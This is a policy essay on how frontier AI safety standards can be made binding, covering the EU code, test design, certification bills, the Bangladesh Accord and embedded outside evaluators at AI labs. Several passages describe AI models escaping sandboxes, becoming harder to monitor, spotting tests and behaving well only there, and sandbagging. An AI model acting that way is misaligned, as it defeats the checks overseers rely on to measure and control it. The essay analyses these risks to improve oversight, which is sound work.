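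In November the Commission asked OpenAI and Anthropic how many incidents had occurred, where the EU was affected and what the companies had changed. It also asked about reports that newer models were becoming harder to monitor. Uuk (2026) summarises these questions in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*, along with an open letter from three nonprofits to EU leaders. The letter, supported by researchers and two members of the European Parliament, called for inspections and, if necessary, fines or the removal of models from the market. By early December the AI Office had not announced a fine or ordered any lab to withdraw a model.

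The letter's signatories also worried that the most demanding duties depend on what companies report about themselves. A lab chooses its risk tiers, runs most of the tests and describes the results. The AI Office has 36 people, so it can check some of this but can't repeat every test for every new model.

### Precise about locks, vague about danger

Analysts at CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, judged that the safety chapter sets a minimum standard well beyond industry practice at the time. The chapter is also technically literate. Its drafters knew that a test can underestimate a model if testers give it poor tools, and that a model might deliberately perform badly. They required the lab to show the regulator at least five random samples of what the model did in each relevant test, as well as the scores.

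The chapter is more specific about security than about biological weapons, though. It sets how strongly a lab must encrypt stored models, and it requires the lab to be able to resist an attack by about ten experienced professionals with several months and up to €1 million. For biological weapons, it gives no figure for how capable a model may be, so each lab chooses its own limit. One lab could stop at a model that makes a novice twice as likely to succeed and another at ten times as likely, and both could comply if they justified their choice.

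This difference reflects the state of the science more than bad drafting. Security engineers have had decades to learn which locks work, but nobody has comparable experience of judging how much a model's help would increase the chance of an attack. *The Coordination Gap in Frontier AI Safety Policies* (Mengesha, 2026) also argues that companies resist fixed triggers because ambiguity preserves their bargaining power. Both explanations are probably true, which is another reason to ask what limits the labs use themselves.

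The code often uses "appropriate" or "state of the art" instead of numbers. Its glossary defines best practice as what developers of these models accept, and the state of the art as the forefront of research beyond that. This wording avoids the worst mistake of the exposure-limit committee, which treated what industry already achieved as the measure of safety. It also lets the requirement rise without a new round of drafting. But somebody has to decide what the forefront is, and a company will usually know more about that than the official who questions it.

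Even clearly worded rules can need a long explanation. In October 2026, the European Commission published *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice*, a legal analysis of a single commitment on who inside a company should be responsible for risk. It includes a detailed checklist for one of the commitment's three measures. The analysis is useful to companies that want to comply, but it came out 15 months after the code.

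The summer's escapes are a harder test of the drafting. To prevent models from copying themselves out of a lab, the chapter calls for companies to run and test them in closed environments called "sandboxes". It therefore included the right kind of safeguard a year in advance, but it didn't specify how strong a sandbox should be, or how to test one against a model that was good at hacking. The incidents show how a company can have the required safeguard and still have an accident that the safeguard was supposed to prevent. They don't prove that either lab broke the code, and a stricter text might not have prevented them.

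### Why a test score is a poor legal limit

A model's score on a hacking test depends heavily on how someone runs the test, which complicates the simple rule a regulator might prefer, such as banning any model that completes more than 10 per cent of the tasks. A model with a 5 per cent chance of completing each task on any independent attempt would pass this rule with one attempt per task, but with 20 attempts it would complete about 64 per cent of the tasks (1 − 0.95²⁰) and fail. Better tools or instructions can have a similarly large effect. The rule therefore has to specify the number of attempts, the tools and the budget, but a real attacker won't keep to those limits.

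Tests also become less informative over time. Once every new model gets nearly all the answers right, the score no longer distinguishes a dangerous model from a slightly less dangerous one. Published questions can end up in the training data, so a model may recall an answer without having the ability the test was supposed to measure. A lab could also train a model to fail the published questions but keep the dangerous skill.

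The hardest problem is a model that recognises when it is being tested. In 2025 Joe Needham and colleagues gave AI models 1,000 prompts and transcripts, some from tests and some from ordinary use. Given one of each, the best model would have rated the test as more likely to be a test about 83 per cent of the time, where guessing would score 50 per cent. People scored about 92 per cent, which later models may well have matched.

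Suppose a model takes a forbidden shortcut in 2 per cent of its real tasks, but recognises 90 per cent of tests and never takes it in those. The measured rate will then be only 0.2 per cent. If the legal limit is 0.5 per cent, the model passes, although its real rate is four times the limit. Running 100,000 tests instead of 1,000 would make the 0.2 per cent figure more precise but would not bring it closer to the real rate.

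A safety margin can help with more ordinary errors. If outsiders with better tools have previously raised a lab's scores by 15 points, and the lab considers a score of 60 dangerous, it should act at 45. The code requires labs to take such past errors into account. Choosing a margin is much harder for a model that hides its behaviour, because nobody knows how often it recognises the tests.

### Limits, procedures and secret tests

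Standard-setters can still write useful rules, but different kinds of rule fail in different ways.

| | What the rule fixes | Main strength | How it fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed limit | A score or capability that a model may not exceed | Easy to understand and enforce | Goes out of date, and labs can train for it |
| Required procedure | Who tests, with what access, effort and records | Survives changes in the models | A careful process can end in a bad decision |
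| Held-out test | That an independent body tests with questions the lab hasn't seen | Harder to prepare for | Questions leak, and a model may still recognise a test |

The EU code consists mostly of required procedures. This was sensible because the chairs suggested the Commission review the text about every two years, and tests can go out of date much sooner. But procedures alone leave the final judgment with the company, as with the two labs that set different limits for biological weapons. They also take more work to enforce, since an inspector has to judge whether the work was good rather than just compare two numbers.

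Held-out tests would give the inspector some independent evidence. Suppose a model scores 92 per cent on a public test of how reliably it refuses dangerous requests, but 71 per cent on secret questions of the same kind and difficulty. The gap suggests that the lab has trained the model to handle the published questions without making it equally safe elsewhere. Outside evaluators' questions often pass through the lab's own computers, but the code bars the lab from storing or analysing the questions and answers without permission. An evaluator who didn't trust the lab could run the model on separate machines, but would then have to protect that copy from theft.

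Keeping test questions secret doesn't prevent a model from noticing that they look artificial. Evaluators can make tests more realistic, but they also need evidence from outside the test. The code requires labs to monitor their models after release, for example by studying breaches of the usage rules or the hidden reasoning of models that outsiders can't inspect. If a model takes forbidden shortcuts ten times as often in use as it did in testing, the regulator learns that the test didn't predict the model's behavior well. Monitoring can come too late, however, when a single incident could cause serious harm.

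Fixed limits may still be useful as triggers for outside review. A rule could require a lab to pause and call in outside evaluators once a model passes a certain score on a hacking test, without treating a lower score as proof that the model is safe. The evaluators could then focus on whether the lab's safeguards work, which the score doesn't measure. A false alarm would delay the lab somewhat, and a test that had become too easy would trigger a review of every new model until someone replaced it.

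## What makes an agreed standard binding

A rule that a lab must pause and call in outside evaluators works only if somebody can make the lab obey it. Private negotiators can't fine a company or shut it down, so they have to rely on a legislature, a court or a customer to enforce the rule. They can do this in five main ways.

| Legal route | What brings it into play | Who can enforce it |
|---|---|---|
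| Reference in a regulation | A government makes the standard part of its own rules | Inspectors and courts |
| Presumption of conformity | A company chooses to follow the standard | A regulator, if it can show that the company still broke the law |
| Contract with arbitration | A company signs | The other parties to the contract |
| Condition of market access or purchase | A company wants to sell in a country or to a particular buyer | The authority or the buyer |
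| Protection from liability | Somebody sues a company that followed the standard | The court that decides whether the protection applies |

When an American agency adopts a private standard, it normally names a particular edition. The committee can then publish a better edition without changing anyone's legal duties, which is how some of OSHA's rules came to cite outdated editions. If an agency instead adopted whatever the latest edition contains, a private committee could change the law by itself, and courts are wary of that. Access is another problem. Standards organisations pay for much of their work by selling their standards, so people may have to buy a rule to read it. In 2023 a federal appeals court allowed a nonprofit to post such standards online for free. This helps readers, but an organisation that loses sales may come to depend more on its corporate members.

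A presumption of conformity, like the one the EU attaches to harmonised standards, works badly if the standard is poor. A regulator can still act against a dangerous product, but the maker will point out that it followed a standard the European Commission approved.

To bind a seller, a condition of purchase needs proper checks and a buyer willing to go elsewhere. In the United States, Medicare, the public health insurance for older people, pays only hospitals that meet its safety conditions, and it lets private accreditors certify most hospitals. In 2004 the GAO, Congress's audit office, compared the main accreditor's results at 500 hospitals with those of state inspectors. The inspectors had found serious deficiencies at 157 hospitals, and the accreditor had missed them at 123 of those. Even when Medicare learns of a problem, it can't easily stop paying the only hospital in a town. A defence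 ministry that had built its systems around one lab's model would find it similarly hard to stop buying from that lab.

### Senate Bill 813 and its private certifiers

In 2025, California state senator Jerry McNerney proposed offering AI developers protection from liability in return for certification. Reason Foundation's *California's Senate Bill 813 is a novel approach to AI safety* explains that the state's attorney general would have designated private "multistakeholder regulatory organizations" for three years at a time. These organisations would have certified AI models and applications against risks such as cyberattacks and nuclear threats. They would have had to be financially independent and publish a report every year. A certified developer would have gained an affirmative defence, which can defeat a lawsuit if the defendant proves it.

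The idea came from Fathom, a nonprofit that campaigned for the bill. In a negligence case, a court decides after an accident whether the company took reasonable care, and a developer can't be sure in advance what the court will decide. In *How Fathom's Research Led Us to Propose Multistakeholder Regulatory Organizations*, Freedman describes certification as a way to provide that certainty for claims of personal injury and property damage. Every state has negligence law, so he expected a standard of care defined in one state to influence the others. In Fathom's polls, 65 per cent of voters said they would trust a coalition of AI companies, scholars and policy experts to set the rules, compared with 45 per cent for the federal government.

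Whether a lab would volunteer depends on how much it expects lawsuits to cost. If it expects a 2 per cent chance each year of losing a $500 million case (invented figures), full protection is worth $10 million a year, and it will pay $4 million for certification. If it puts the chance at 0.5 per cent, the protection is worth $2.5 million, and it won't. A legislature that makes AI companies harder to sue therefore weakens their reason to seek certification.

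Developers could also look for the most lenient certifier, much as bond issuers shopped for good ratings before 2008. The attorney general could drop a certifier that was too lenient, but might not notice until a model it had certified hurt someone. The injured person could then lose in court because the developer had passed that certifier's inadequate test.

The Reason Foundation, which generally favours free markets, liked the bill's voluntary approach but warned that certifiers might gradually acquire coercive powers without proper government supervision, as a court found FINRA had done. The bill stalled in the state Senate's Appropriations Committee in 2025, and California instead passed a law that requires large developers to publish their safety frameworks. The liability bargain therefore remains untested in AI.

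### The Bangladesh Accord

Contracts have a longer record of making agreed standards binding. On 24 April 2013 Rana Plaza, a building near Dhaka that housed several garment factories, collapsed and killed more than 1,100 people. Large cracks had appeared the day before, but managers ordered the workers back inside. At least two of the factories had passed the kind of audit that Western clothing brands relied on.

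Before the Rana Plaza factory collapse, unions and campaigners had asked clothing brands to sign a binding safety agreement. According to Clean Clothes Campaign, a labour rights network, Gap contributed to the text but announced in October 2012 that it would rely on its own monitoring. Only two companies signed, too few for the agreement to take effect. After the collapse, brands had to explain why their labels were in the rubble, and refusing to sign became much riskier. According to WBCSD's *Bangladesh Accord on Fire and Building Safety*, brands and unions signed the Accord, a five-year contract, on 15 May 2013, three weeks after the disaster. More than 200 companies eventually joined.

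The *Accord on Fire and Building Safety in Bangladesh* gave brands and unions three seats each on a steering committee, with a neutral chair from the ILO. The committee would try to reach consensus and otherwise decide by majority vote. The brands paid for the programme, with a cap on each company's share (Retail Council of Canada, 2018). But a chief safety inspector who worked for none of the brands or factories directed the engineers.

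The engineers' reports went to the factory's managers and its workers' representatives, and the committee had to publish them within six weeks. If an owner still refused to make repairs after a series of warnings, every signatory had to stop buying from that factory. This was a stronger threat than losing a single customer, because an owner could hardly replace 200. The brands also had to negotiate prices that made the repairs affordable, so that a brand could not demand new fire doors while pushing for cheaper shirts.

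The Accord covered about 1,600 factories, and its engineers found more than 100,000 hazards. By its own figures, factories had repaired about 85 per cent of the original hazards when its five-year term ended in 2018, and more than 90 per cent two years later. Many repairs were late, and in 2018 only around one factory in ten had finished all its repairs. These percentages also count a missing exit sign the same as a weak column. The programme left out some dangers, including boilers, which its engineers did not inspect. In 2017 a boiler explosion killed more than ten people at Multifabs, a factory the Accord covered.

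### Taking a brand to arbitration

If a union thought a brand had broken the agreement, it could complain to the steering committee, which had 21 days to decide. Either side could then appeal to binding arbitration, in which private judges decide the case. Courts in the brand's home country could enforce an award under the New York Convention, a treaty on foreign arbitral awards. Kluwer Arbitration Blog's *Arbitrating Bangladesh Labor Rights* (2013) supported this approach because it could hold a company accountable at home for breaking a promise about factories abroad.

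Two global union federations, IndustriALL and UNI, brought cases against two brands in 2016. According to IndustriALL's *Settlement reached with global fashion brand in Bangladesh Accord arbitration*, the unions accused the brands of failing to make suppliers finish repairs on time and failing to negotiate terms that let the suppliers pay for them. The brands argued that the claims were inadmissible because the steering committee had not properly decided them first. Covington (2018), the unions' law firm, reports that the tribunal ruled the claims admissible on 4 September 2017.

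One brand settled in December 2017 and the other on 17 January 2018. IndustriALL reported that the January settlement provided $2 million for repairs at more than 150 factories and $300,000 for a fund to support workers. The two settlements covered over 200 factories, according to LALIVE's *The accord on fire and building safety in Bangladesh* (2018). The tribunal closed both cases in July, after the brands met the terms (The Independent (Bangladesh)'s *Bangladesh Accord arbitration cases closed*, 2018).

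This was an achievement for the unions, but $2 million is only about $13,000 for each of 150 factories, and a full set of repairs often cost hundreds of thousands. The brands' names are still confidential, so customers couldn't add to the pressure. Because both cases settled, the tribunal never decided how fast a brand had to act, and no court had to enforce an award. The best evidence that the clause had force is that two large companies paid to avoid a ruling.

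### The company-run rival and the backlash

Gap, Walmart and other mostly North American companies set up the Alliance for Bangladesh Worker Safety in July 2013. Like the Accord, it inspected factories, published results and dropped suppliers, but unions were not parties to it and couldn't take its members to arbitration. The Alliance covered fewer than half as many factories as the Accord. When it closed at the end of 2018, it reported that its factories had completed 93 per cent of repairs and that 428 had finished all of them, a better completion rate than the Accord's.

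The figures don't show that a binding contract produced faster repairs than a company programme, because the two programmes shared many factories and each graded its own work. In 2016 labour groups compared the programmes' reports on shared factories and accused the Alliance of describing repairs as on track when they were overdue. Outsiders could make that comparison only because the reports were public. Competition from the Accord may also have made the Alliance stricter than it would have been alone, which would make the contract's effect larger than the comparison suggests, but this can't be tested.

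The Accord had left the factory owners off its steering committee, although they had to pay for most repairs. One of them complained to the Bangladeshi High Court, which in 2018 ordered the Accord's local office to stop work by the end of November. A higher court postponed the closure several times. The government said its own inspectors could take over, but the unions and brands doubted it.

In May 2019 the Accord agreed with the manufacturers' association to hand over its inspections, and a new body, the RMG Sustainability Council, took them over in June 2020. Its board gives equal numbers of seats to brands, unions and manufacturers, so brands and manufacturers can together outvote the unions. In 2021 brands and unions signed a successor agreement that kept arbitration against the brands. The contract could still bind a company in Sweden or New York, but inspectors could work in Bangladesh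 only as long as the country's government and courts let them.

### Why inspectors need workers beside them

Even where inspectors are welcome, they visit a factory only occasionally, while its workers are there every day. American evidence suggests that organised workers make inspections more effective.

The economist David Weil's *Enforcing OSHA* (1991) compared inspections at unionised and non-union manufacturing plants in the 1980s. Workers at both kinds of plant had the same legal rights to request an inspection and accompany the inspector. But the chance of an inspection following a worker's complaint was up to 45 per cent higher at unionised plants, and the chance of a planned inspection up to 15 per cent higher. Inspections of unionised plants also lasted longer and led to larger penalties, and workers were more likely to accompany the inspector. These differences are unsurprising,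 because a non-union worker who complained risked being fired and had nobody to help with the paperwork.

Weil measured enforcement rather than safety, and a plant could receive more fines without becoming any safer. More dangerous plants might also attract both unions and inspectors, and comparing plants of similar size and industry only partly removes this problem.

Alison Morantz, a law professor at Stanford, came closer to measuring safety in *Coal Mine Safety* (2013). She compared injury records from unionised and non-union underground coal mines in the United States between 1993 and 2010, adjusting for differences such as size and location. Unionised mines had 14 to 32 per cent fewer traumatic injuries, such as amputations and fractures, and 29 to 83 per cent fewer deaths. The range for deaths is wide because deaths are rare.

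Unionised mines also reported more injuries in total. Morantz thought their miners were probably more willing to report minor injuries that are easy to hide, such as a sore back. Unlike Scholz in his study of American states, she could give more weight to injuries that almost everyone reports, such as a broken leg.

She could not assign unions to mines at random, though, and the safer mines may have differed in ways her data didn't capture. Earlier studies of the 1970s and 1980s found no sign that unions made mines safer. Her results also don't separate the effect of inspections from the effects of other things a union does, such as training miners or protecting those who refuse to enter an unsafe tunnel.

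### What an inspector in a lab has to see

An inspector in a lab would need the finished AI model, saved versions from training, records of what the model did inside the company, the results of failed tests and the model's raw reasoning. Most of all, the inspector would need employees who can say which of several thousand records are worth opening.

In 2026 labs began to let outsiders see some of this. The White House accord of 29 September calls for four layers of control: internal controls, an internal team to check them, an outside auditor and a board committee that receives everyone's reports (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). Dario Amodei told reporters that the accord was only "a start" (Basu, 2026, *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*). Unlike the brands in Bangladesh, the labs made no promise to a party that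 could take them to arbitration.

Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced on 15 October that a team from the model-testing group METR had begun receiving "employee-like access". EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that six METR employees work in Anthropic's offices and can use its internal tools about as freely as the company's own risk assessors.

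A month later, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named four organisations that would assess its models from inside the company: Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce. Each works on its own subject under its own terms. METR's first assessment, for example, is to look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, a kind of training by trial and reward.

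| | METR at Anthropic | Transluce at OpenAI | Apollo Research at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Access | Internal tools, much like Anthropic's own risk assessors | A handful of models and selected tests, for six weeks | Selected models, training records and staff, for four months |
| What the company can keep out of the report | Anything it places in agreed categories of sensitive information | Non-public information, and all results on internal-only models | Confidential information, and most of what employees say unless OpenAI confirms it |
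| Power to stop a release | None | None | None |

Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* acknowledges these limits. OpenAI approves the people Transluce sends and decides whether to expand their access, which Transluce says isn't comparable to an employee's. But Transluce can publish what it asked for and what OpenAI refused. Transluce takes no payment for the pilot, although OpenAI supplies the computing power. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, praised the choice of assessors but thought the programme fell short of Sam Altman's September pledge to match Anthropic's.

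Judging by Weil's results, access to employees is the most worrying gap. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports that if an employee whom OpenAI hasn't pre-approved contacts Apollo's team, Apollo must tell OpenAI before having a substantive conversation. An engineer with bad news about a manager's project might well decide not to contact Apollo. Sydney Von Arx, the founder of the research group Nightingale, also complained that none of the assessors can read the company's internal messages. OpenAI replied that no standards for this kind of work exist yet, that it expects to deepen these relationships, and that assessors may ask to speak to other staff.

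A lab has some reason to control these conversations, since a careless remark could reveal a trade secret. But it could protect the secret by binding the evaluator to confidentiality, without learning which employee talked.

### Who may publish

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) shows how much a company can remove from a report without vetoing it. The report examined how far AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. Anthropic let METR publish its main conclusions but redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, because that evidence could help other developers. METR could disclose the redactions and describe the missing evidence in general terms.

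METR found that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, and that AI probably accounted for most of the acceleration. A committee of the British parliament asked Anthropic about the redactions in METR's report. On 4 December the company refused to supply the missing material, even to the committee, and accepted that this "makes it hard for others to verify METR's work" (White, 2026, *METR's Report on Artificial Intelligence Research and Development at Anthropic*).

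Anthropic's concern is reasonable, since publishing a faster way to train models could speed up the race it wants to slow. But that is a better reason to withhold the method from competitors than from a public authority that can keep it secret. Redactions this large are also not inevitable. METR's earlier *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, which covered Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, says that, apart from stated exceptions, the companies redacted nothing important to its conclusions.

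Anthropic also decides whether a particular fact belongs in one of the agreed categories. An arbitrator with a security clearance could settle disputes over this instead, within the 21 days the garment agreement gave its committee. Under Transluce's terms, its full report goes to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. This is only a partial alternative, because that committee can read what the public can't but belongs to the organisation under assessment.

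An agreed standard also needs a limit on how long findings can be withheld. *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026) reports that in September OpenAI published principles under which assessors would give a company time to fix problems before publishing them. This delay makes sense for a security hole that criminals could use immediately, but less sense for a finding that a model deceives its users, who could protect themselves if they knew. The EU code's normal limit of 30 business days is a usable maximum, and an evaluator could publish sooner when secrecy protected only the company.

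### Who can stop a release

None of these outside evaluators can stop a release. OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee can, so Transluce could at least warn people with that power. *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026) argues that METR can't be a serious check because Anthropic can revoke any authority METR has, and because some METR staff have close social ties to people at AI companies. METR discloses those ties, and in such a small field a complete ban on friendships would leave few competent evaluators. The revocable access is harder to excuse, because an evaluator who hopes to be invited back has a reason to soften its criticism, even if nobody mentions it.

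A contract could give evaluators a temporary power to stop a release, like the power Norwegian safety representatives have. A serious finding would pause the release for a week while an outside panel decided whether to extend the pause. Some pauses would be mistakes. If each pause cost a lab $10 million and only one in 20 prevented an accident, each prevented accident would cost $200 million (invented figures again). That would be well worth paying to prevent a severe cyberattack, but not to prevent a chatbot from saying something embarrassing, so the contract should reserve the power for a short list of dangers.

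### Labs that leave or work abroad

A voluntary arrangement binds a lab only until the lab finds it inconvenient. A contract can make leaving slower and more expensive. The garment brands signed up for five years, and labs could promise to give a year's notice and to finish any inspection already under way. Each lab could also deposit money that it would lose by breaking the agreement. If an early release were worth $300 million to a lab, a $100 million deposit wouldn't deter it. But the parties can't set the deposit as high as they like, because American courts refuse to enforce a penalty far out of proportion to the harm that a breach would cause the other side.

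Public promises have some legal force even without a contract. The Federal Trade Commission can treat a company's false statements to consumers as deceptive, and it has often done so over broken privacy promises. A lab might face a deception case if it advertised outside testing and then secretly dropped it, but probably not if it announced that it was withdrawing.

In Bangladesh, the brands pressured factories that had signed nothing by agreeing when to stop buying from them. The nearest equivalents for a frontier lab are the companies that sell it computing power and the large customers that buy its models. If they all agreed to drop any lab that failed inspection, a lab couldn't avoid being dropped by leaving the safety agreement. But a joint refusal to deal with another company can violate American antitrust law, and some of the cloud companies own shares in the labs they would have to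 cut off. A government could avoid both problems by making inspection a legal condition of buying computing power on the scale that frontier labs need.

If a lab has signed an agreement to arbitrate, an award against it can be enforced abroad. More than 170 countries, including the United States and China, belong to the New York Convention. Their courts will usually enforce an award of money, though they may refuse if it conflicts with the country's public policy. An order to withdraw a model would be harder to enforce, especially if the lab's government considered the model vital to national defence. The Bangladeshi court order and the US order of June 2026, which barred foreign nationals from Anthropic's newest models, suggest that national authorities could interfere. An order like the US one could also keep foreign evaluators out of a lab that wanted to let them in.

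Foreign evaluators also depend on the lab's consent. *Anthropic skirts UK safety review amid rising AI transparency concerns* (Ruberry, 2026) reports that in September Anthropic declined to submit its latest model to a British government institute for testing. Britain could have insisted if the law had made testing a condition of selling the model there. The EU has set such a condition, and its rules apply to any company that puts a general-purpose model on its market, wherever the company is based.

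Market access gives a country much less power over a lab that sells nothing there. A Chinese or American lab could use a dangerous model only internally, and European officials might not learn of it until after an accident. If a lab released a model for anyone to download, evaluators could test it without permission, but no regulator could retrieve the copies.
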